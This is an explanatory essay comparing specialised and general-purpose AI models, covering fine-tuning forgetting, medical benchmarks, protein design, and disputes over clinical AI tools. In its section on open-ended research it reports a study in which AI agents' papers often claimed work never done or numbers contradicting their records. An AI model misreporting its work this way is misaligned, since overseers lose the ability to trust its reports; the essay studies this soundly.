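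Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured both sides of the trade-off in 19 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a model before and after fine-tuning. Eight of the tuned models specialised in mathematics, eight in programming and three in estimating the nutrients in a meal. These are some of the average scores:

| Fine-tuned for | What the test measured | Before | After |
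| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Solving competition problems | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| | Following instructions | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Programming | Solving programming problems | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| | Following instructions | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Nutrition | Average error of estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| | Recognising that a message isn't about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |
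| | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The gains in the chosen field were large, but scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. One nutrition model responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

Many tasks in specialist fields also require skills from outside the field. A supporter of specialised systems could argue that a nutrition model doesn't need to chat, but a user who describes a meal in Spanish wants an answer in Spanish. *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives the example of legal calculations, which require legal knowledge and arithmetic that the model learned elsewhere.

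Forgetting can also be uneven between fields. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematical reasoning and tested it on multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. Its performance dropped 12.0% in engineering, 3.7% in law and 0.4% in biology. It even dropped 0.9% in mathematics, so training in a field doesn't guarantee better results on every test in that field.

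Continued pretraining seems to do less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting in models given continued pretraining on code or mathematics, with less in larger models. It also found that gains in the chosen field rarely helped elsewhere. This counts against the argument for broad models that reasoning learned in one field transfers to others, at least when the training is added late.

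One of developers' two usual remedies for forgetting is to mix general examples, or "replay" data, into the field's training set, which gives the other fields some weight again. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) adapted a model to medicine with 17% medical data and 83% general data, so the weight for medicine was 0.17 rather than 1. The best mixture differs between fields, and finding it takes a lot of computation. By the counting method in *Finetune Once*, trying every ratio from 1:1 to 1:5 means processing 20 times as much data as the field's own set contains.

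The other remedy is to train only a few parameters, by using adapters or freezing part of the model, as *RAFT* (2026) explains. This limits how much the model can change, and therefore how much it can forget, but it also limits what it can learn about the new field. Smaller training steps can help for a similar reason, according to *HyperRepair* (2026).

### A medical model that did worse on medical jargon

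In one study, fine-tuning a model on medical data did not improve its scores on two tests of medical vocabulary, where one would expect it to help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter models, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The first task was to choose the right definition, from five similar ones, for a term in a sentence from a patient's record. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%. The second was to judge whether a layperson would probably fail to understand the term. Half of the terms counted as jargon, so guessing would give 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%.

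On this second task, UltraMedical called too many words jargon. Of the 368 terms that it got wrong and the general model got right, 367 were ordinary terms it had labelled as jargon, such as "tablet", "vaccination" and "elevated". The general model instead missed some jargon, such as the medical senses of "dressings" and "compression". UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks.

To find the cause, Keng and Sun split each model's output into the direct contributions of 1,056 internal components. The score for a possible answer is Σ wⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is the contribution of component j and wⱼ is its weight, normally 1. Fine-tuning had strengthened components that push towards the answer "jargon". The most useful components were largely the same in both models, so as far as one can tell from direct contributions, fine-tuning had not reorganised the model's knowledge of jargon. Keng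 and Sun think it strengthened those components because most of the difficult terms in medical training text are specialised, so the model learned to treat a clinical setting as a sign of jargon.

The researchers then used software to learn new weights for the components. In UltraMedical, this reduced the weights of two components that favoured "jargon" to almost zero, and accuracy on the second task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half of the gap to the general model. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by one point, which is consistent with UltraMedical having a particular bias to correct.

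The difference on definitions was small, and it shrank to 74.7% against 74.4% when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The jargon labels are also debatable. Expert annotators had picked out the terms in the source collection as hard for someone with a seventh-grade education. Of the terms they kept, Keng and Sun reclassified about a quarter as ordinary because an everyday dictionary definition was close to the medical one. Some of the answers counted as UltraMedical's mistakes would have been correct by the annotators' standard.

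The study also compares only one pair of models. Keng and Sun tried to fine-tune a medical version under controlled conditions, but it wasn't reliable enough to use, so they can't say whether the bias came from medical training itself or from some detail of how UltraMedical's developers did it. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning generally improved small models on medical tasks. A buyer has good reason to test a medical model, including its calibration, rather than rely on the label.

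### Combining general and specialised models

Developers can combine a fine-tuned model with the original, which is how Tang and colleagues avoided most of the forgetting. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question and this answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The combination scored 53.8% on the competition mathematics problems, close to the fine-tuned model's 56.0%. It also correctly identified 98.0% of the messages that weren't about food.

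The method also worked across companies. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 on English meal descriptions. Adding answers from a fine-tuned model of only 4 billion parameters to its prompt reduced the error to 14.1, lower than either model achieved alone. This is good evidence for the specialised view, because a small model supplied something that a strong general-purpose one lacked. However, the small model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same collection as the test questions.

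Protein design is a more ambitious example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for small binders. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that the specialised model SolubleMPNN then chose the amino acids, and that two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. A partner company made and tested 322 of them.

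Of these, 35 bound their targets, or 10.9%. All five targets had at least one binder, but a single target accounted for 18 of the 35. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% that the creators of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, reported in 2023. OpenAI points out that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding. The two experiments also shared only some of their targets, so the figures can't show which model designs better shapes.

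In computer tests, general-purpose models have caught up with specialised systems on some parts of protein work but remain far behind on others. 凤凰网 reports that on MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. At predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino acids, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.93 for ESMFold2, according to Faisal.

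Anthropic had divided the work differently three months earlier. Its Claude models planned the project, chose where on each target the designs should bind, and installed and ran specialised open-source programs that generated the shapes and sequences. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. The targets and filters differed from OpenAI's, so this isn't a fair comparison either. On one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

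Claude worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words, roughly a third of it scientific guidance. Shanehsazzadeh describes the prompt as what an expert designer knows about running such a project. This complicates the argument from unwritten judgement, because a general-purpose model could use that judgement without further training, but only after someone with experience had written it down. Specialised models still did the technical work.

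### Specialised graders

On this view, a grader needs the field's standards as much as the system it marks does. Developers can fine-tune a grader on experts' marks, or on publication records if it judges research. They can also use retrieval to give it current guidelines. In protein design, specialised models already act as graders. Shanehsazzadeh had Claude rank its designs by a score from specialised structure predictors. Of the designs ranked first, 49% bound their targets, compared with 27% of all designs, so the ranking helped identify designs that bind.

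Fine-tuning a language model to grade is riskier, because a grader has to follow a rubric exactly. The programming models that Tang and colleagues tested lost 30 points on following instructions. A medical grader with a similar loss might know more medicine and still apply the criteria badly. Bias is another risk. If a hospital used the two models from the jargon study to check letters to patients for difficult words, chance-corrected agreement with the study's labels would be about 0.18 for the general model and 0.06 for UltraMedical. Both are very poor, and UltraMedical's overconfidence would make it harder to decide which of its verdicts a person should check.

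A specialised grader may not be very independent either. If developers fine-tune it from the same general-purpose model that wrote the answers, it could inherit many of the same errors, much as UltraMedical kept most of its base model's useful components. With retrieval, even the model that wrote the answers can catch such errors by comparing an answer with a current guideline instead of relying on memory.

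## The view that high test scores do not amount to expertise

Supporters of broad models and of specialised ones both argue mainly from test scores. Sceptics think these scores are weak evidence for either side. In their view, a high score shows that a system does well in the test's format, which is a poor guide to whether it will do dependable work in practice.

Exams are a reasonable guide to people's expertise because related human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has usually also spent time with patients, and may notice when a patient has left something out. A language model can pass the exam without this experience or skill. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that licensing exams, on which models now score almost perfectly, don't reflect how complex and varied clinical practice is. It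 instead sorts medical uses of AI into five categories, including decisions about diagnosis and treatment, writing clinical notes, and communicating with patients.

Sceptics can accept that models know some medicine or law. They only have to show that test scores overstate models' dependable ability by an unknown amount, which can happen in several ways.

### Contamination

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's questions from its training data and always gets those right, and that it gets a share a of the others right. Its score is

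S = c + (1 − c)a

If a model scores 90% and has memorised 30% of the questions, it would get (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 86%, of new questions right. This difference hardly changes whether we would judge that the model knows the field, but it is big enough to reverse the order of two models a few points apart. Contamination inflates scores more on hard benchmarks, where models score lower. A model that scores 50% with the same 30% memorised would get only 29% of new questions right.

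People outside the company that trained a model rarely know how many of a test's questions were in the training data, so careful researchers write new questions or use unpublished ones. This keeps the model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still sometimes answer a new question in an old format without the skill the question is supposed to test.

### Shortcuts in the question format

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut in which a model might diagnose pneumonia from a cough and a fever, which often appear with it in text, without reading the X-ray. The researchers, all at Microsoft, tested for such shortcuts by altering medical questions and checking where the models failed. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

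Their first test used multiple-choice questions with medical images from two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Six models answered the questions with the images and then without them. The 2025 preprint gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
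| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Most of the models lost surprisingly little accuracy when the images were removed. This alone doesn't show that they lack expertise, because many of the questions also describe the patient, and the description may be enough to answer them. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing.

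One can correct these scores for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from five options, its score is k + 0.2(1 − k). For GPT-5, k is 58% with the images and 22% without them, so more than a third of its success beyond guessing did not require the images.

In another test, the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. When all four had been replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. This suggests that the original wrong options had given it clues, either because it had seen the question before or because the options that question writers choose hint at the right one. With the images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, so GPT-5 evidently does use the images and can easily rule out unrelated options when it sees them.

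GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably what a doctor should do. But every model's prompt included an instruction to reply only with an option, which partly explains why the others didn't refuse.

### Irrelevant changes and relevant ones

The order of the options shouldn't affect a diagnosis. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options on the 175 questions, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. With images it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. The researchers treat the fall as a sign that models rely on the position of the options, and say the rise may be due to chance. But the fall amounts to ten questions and the rise to eight, so chance could explain much of both. The stronger point is that every model they shuffled options for did worse without the images. Even so, this happened only when essential information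 was missing, and Ku found no meaningful effect of option order on the LSAT. (The medical study NOHARM also includes a test of reworded cases.)

In a more revealing test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, so that this option became the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. This suggests that the models had partly learned which answer goes with a question, rather than reading the image each time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The models still answered about half the questions correctly, far more than they would have by guessing.

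### Confident error

Gu and colleagues also read the explanations that models gave for their answers. Some explanations used a plausible rule that was wrong for the case. Others described details that weren't in the image, or reached the right answer by describing an image the model had never received. A user reading such an explanation has no reason to doubt it.

A study that tested 20 models on 1,245 real orthopaedic cases found a similar problem in specialised models, according to Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026). The best scored above 90% on multiple choice but only about 60% on open-ended tasks that combined text and images. Models often described what the patient's notes suggested an X-ray would show, rather than what it showed. The medical models had no consistent advantage over general-purpose ones.

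Confident errors create extra work even when they are rare. If a system gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones in the same confident tone, its user has to check all 100 to find the 5 errors.

### Were the models too old?

One objection to the Microsoft study is that its models were out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time *Nature Medicine* published the study, and GPT-6.2 followed within months. Gu and colleagues themselves found that newer models did better under the altered conditions, although they called the gains modest.

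The reply is fair as far as the exact figures go, but tests from 2026 still find serious errors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill.

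The newest results are better. Yesil (December 2026) reported in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* that leading models almost always handle questions about children's symptoms correctly, but still give dangerous advice on particular groups of questions. If this holds up, the sceptics' case becomes narrower. Most parents would get good advice, but the average score would be a poor guide to the risk for a parent whose question fell into one of those groups.

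### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

The tests above all leave out the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms.

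The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three each used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants played the patient, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

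The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model, and then its users, got things right:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
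| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

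Much of the information never reached the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and the user's first message left out important facts in 16 of them. A doctor would have asked for those facts, but the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of the 16.

Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the users' answers. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but users included at most about half of those suggestions in their answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

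The models' inconsistency was partly to blame. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also found that benchmark scores didn't predict how well people did with the models' help. They tested the same models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Simulations in which language models played the patients didn't predict the results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about studies such as Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, in which a language model supplied the facts of the case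 on request.

The study has limits. Its participants were acting as patients, and real patients may describe their symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, before most people had used a model that reasons at length. They expect newer or specialised models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the gains would reach users.

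A defender of the models could also blame the users for the failures. The strength of this defence depends on who will use the system. A doctor's expertise includes getting the facts from a worried layperson and making sure the advice is understood, so a chatbot for the public needs these skills too. These skills matter less if the user is a doctor. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

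### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, where part of the work is deciding what a good result would be.

A plausible reason for such a gap is that when a program can check the result, a model can try hundreds of variations and keep the best, and developers can use the same check to train the model. Neither works well if an expert needs days to judge each attempt.

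Their main evidence comes from a study in which all three took part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other detecting failures in a type of neural network. They gave each question to an agent, a model that works through a task on its own with software tools. The papers' findings weren't online, so the agent couldn't have memorised them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

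The researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments in a few days, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents rejected these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When reviews were critical, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of the budget for running the model unspent.

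The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, also acknowledges that the study's organisers are known for a particular position in this debate. Some experts told *Nature* that tighter controls on the agent would have prevented some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent used more realistic data, but otherwise repeated most of the mistakes.

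Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, supports the argument with a larger sample. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions, along with the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. The shadow evaluations had found no such deception in the final papers, so how often agents misreport their work seems to vary a good deal with the set-up.

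Agents can do badly even on verifiable tasks. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, although a program could measure that improvement. The agents may have lacked new ideas rather than a way to check them.

OpenAI's figures for its own research support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. On this argument, the agents should have done better at writing the code, because code is easier to test than a judgement about whether a training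 run looks healthy.

There is good evidence of a gap in original research, but little evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring both kinds of task at least twice, and the shadow evaluations are a single measurement. Where repeated measurements exist, some open-ended work has improved quickly. OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46%. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview also did far better than GPT-4 on cases about managing a patient's care.

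### What would show the sceptics wrong

Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that could have done a task but fails because a website's check for human users blocks it. A sceptic who dismisses high scores but accepts low ones is therefore inconsistent.

Repeating the Oxford study with current models would test this view. If people using the models did much better than a control group, the main evidence that models' knowledge doesn't reach users would be out of date. The case against the view would be even stronger if models with higher benchmark scores also produced better results for their users, because sceptics say the scores don't predict those results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists trials in which models match or beat clinicians at diagnosis and at planning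 care, but notes that most of them use simulated cases and that they don't establish safety or effectiveness with real patients.

To answer the argument that models rely on shortcuts, a model would have to change its answer when the image changes, keep it when only the order of the options changes, and indicate when there isn't enough information to answer. Giving doctors the same altered questions would help, because people also guess from the options. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for tests that cover the reasoning, the safety of each step and the use of resources as well as the final answer. A model that did well on all of these would be hard to dismiss as merely a good test-taker.

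For open-ended research, Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models and more papers. Their view would be much weaker if the original authors started accepting the agents' papers, particularly if the reviewers didn't know which papers came from an AI.

### Graders under the same suspicion

A grader's agreement with human experts is also a test score, and shortcuts can inflate it. If longer answers in a sample tend to be better, a grader that rewards length will agree with the experts fairly often, but it will also approve a long answer with a dangerous mistake in it. Researchers could check for this the way Gu and colleagues checked their models. They could insert a wrong dose into a good answer and see whether the mark falls, or reword the answer and see whether the mark stays the same.

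In the shadow evaluations, the agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts. The reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, including that the personality traits in one study looked hand-picked. They never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher verdicts might have pushed the agents to change direction.

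Invented experiments are harder for a grader to catch. A grader that sees only the finished paper can't check whether the work behind it took place, and most of the papers in Welleck's study failed on that kind of point. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own. The study also uses reviews that consider the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code and results.

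## Do specialised medical tools beat general-purpose models?

In June 2026, one group of American researchers reported that general-purpose models answered doctors' questions better than specialised tools, and another reported the reverse. Both groups collected questions that doctors had put to an AI system at work, then asked other doctors to judge the answers without knowing which system wrote them. A third group, led from Stanford and Harvard, measured how often advice from such systems could seriously harm a patient, and found that the specialised tools did best.

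The dispute is mostly about OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions and gives references. Like its competitor UpToDate Expert AI, it combines a language model with retrieval from medical sources. Outsiders know little else about how either product works, so it is hard to explain why one does better or worse in a comparison.

### The NYU study

Eric Oermann told a reporter that his laboratory at NYU Langone Health in New York wanted to check the claim that retrieval from good medical sources improves answers (article reproduced in *DAILY NEWS CLIP*, 2026). In the first version of the laboratory's study, Vishwanath and Oermann (2025) noted that specialised tools have a reputation for being safer than general-purpose models, although independent researchers have rarely measured this.

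*Nature Medicine* published the final version of the NYU group's study on 12 June 2026, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' criticisms and the researchers' replies. The group compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models that could search the web: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench and 100 real queries. The general-purpose models led on all three sets.

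The real queries are the best evidence of the three, and the NYU group now agrees. Clinicians at NYU Langone had sent these queries to the hospital's own secure version of GPT during routine care, so no model could have seen them in training. Twelve American physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians scoring each answer, for a total of 1,800 sets of scores. The NYU group also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears in Google searches, as a baseline.

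| System | Average score (1 to 4) | Queries refused | Problems in raters' notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

The three general-purpose models scored close together. OpenEvidence, UpToDate and the free summary that comes with a Google search also scored close to one another. The only statistically significant differences were between the two groups.

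The physicians rarely agreed about individual answers, which casts some doubt on these scores. Their agreement, corrected for chance using Krippendorff's alpha, was only between 0.10 and 0.20. The NYU group replied that 89 to 95% of scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale when the averages are all above 3.

The group also divided the scores into acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), and reported agreement of 0.55 to 0.83 on a variant of kappa. For two categories, this variant is 2p − 1, where p is the share of answers on which raters agree, so the raters agreed on about 78 to 92% of answers. The formula assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so unlike Cohen's kappa, it doesn't correct for raters who approve almost everything.

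The physicians agreed much more about the systems than about single answers, and all 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the specialised tools. This is possible because each physician scored about 150 answers, and random differences mostly cancel out over that many, though a bias that all the physicians share does not. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, said in the JMIR news article *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that overall ratings favour general-purpose models because those models are more fluent and conversational.

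OpenEvidence's worst score was 2.84, for clarity, and the NYU group concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. But the raters' notes suggest that missing content was also a problem. Physicians who gave a score of 1 or 2 could explain why, and the researchers sorted 101 of these notes by type of problem. Of the 52 problems noted for OpenEvidence, 13 concerned disorganised answers, 15 concerned incomplete clinical content, and 12 concerned omissions important for safety. Each general-purpose model had between two and four safety omissions. The notes were optional and the researchers created the categories afterwards, so the counts are only suggestive.

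Physicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained invented information, and the six systems did not differ significantly in how often this happened. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because the NYU group had only 100 questions. If one system gave harmful answers to 3% of questions and another to 6%, researchers would need about 750 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each system answered a different set of questions.

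### What the reviewers objected to

The original manuscript relied on MedQA and HealthBench, with no real queries or human raters. A single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, supplied the grader and made one of the top-scoring models, GPT-5, and called this "epistemic circularity". Even if no questions had leaked, an OpenAI model might do well because OpenAI had trained it to write the kind of answer that OpenAI's graders reward.

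The NYU group responded by adding the 100 real queries and the 12 physicians. It also replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies, removed statistical comparisons between specialised tools and general-purpose models as groups, and limited its conclusion to "particular tasks". The reviewer was only partly satisfied, because the three new graders (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) were also the three general-purpose models being tested.

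The researchers ran the general-purpose models on MedQA and HealthBench in February 2026, but had collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's that November. These products change quickly, so the earlier answers may have been out of date by February. For the real queries, the researchers collected new answers from both tools in February, which is another reason to prefer that part of the study.

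The group also sent its questions to the general-purpose models through an API, an interface that lets software send questions, but typed them by hand into the specialised tools' websites. A website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers said the specialised tools had no public API, and they chose not to match the length and format of answers because layout is part of what a doctor gets from a product. That's reasonable for choosing a product, but it makes the study less useful for testing whether specialisation improves medical content.

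### The companies' response

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. According to Spichak, it accused the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said on X that they had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that his group stands by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the university required, but declined to comment further.

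The group submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but public records don't show whether or when it asked for access. A grudge could have influenced which queries the researchers chose or how they set up the test, but it could hardly have influenced the 12 physicians, who didn't know which system they were scoring. The group has published only its rubric and some examples, so UpToDate's complaint that nobody can reproduce the sample is fair. Publishing all 100 queries and answers would let others check the work.

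Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence also criticised the benchmarks. It showed other models apparently recalling common benchmark questions and their answers, and gave an example in which HealthBench marked its answer 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. Both are good reasons to discount the benchmark results, but neither applies to the real queries. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers added those queries only after reviewers had objected, which is true but doesn't make the queries worse.

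The company has also used such tests in its own marketing. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, three months after the dispute began, it announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

But companies are sometimes right that a test is bad. After the study in which ChatGPT Health often underestimated emergencies, a member of OpenAI's health team replied that the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, with about 85% from one. The test had also prevented the model from asking questions. Kucharski reports that when OpenAI reran the test without that restriction, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently dangerous cases.

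### The study with OpenEvidence's own queries

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 queries (Real-POCQi) that American physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A model lightly reworded the queries to protect privacy. Many are short factual questions, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, or how soon after a birth to recheck blood sugar in a woman with prediabetes.

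OpenEvidence supplied the study's queries, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. Feng analysed the results according to a plan fixed in advance, without knowing which system was which, and the researchers have released the questions, answers and ratings.

Between 16 and 21 June, just after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence emailed a survey to 12,000 physicians. Only 149 (1.2%) completed it, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Each physician received questions from their own specialty, each with two identically formatted answers side by side. On each of five criteria, they rated one answer much better or somewhat better than the other, or called it a tie. Most physicians saw only the text of the answers, but a third also saw the citations.

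The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

It runs from −100%, for a system that always loses, to 100%, for one that always wins. Each system's figure below is an average over its three opponents, in percentage points, for physicians who saw only the text:

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
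| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

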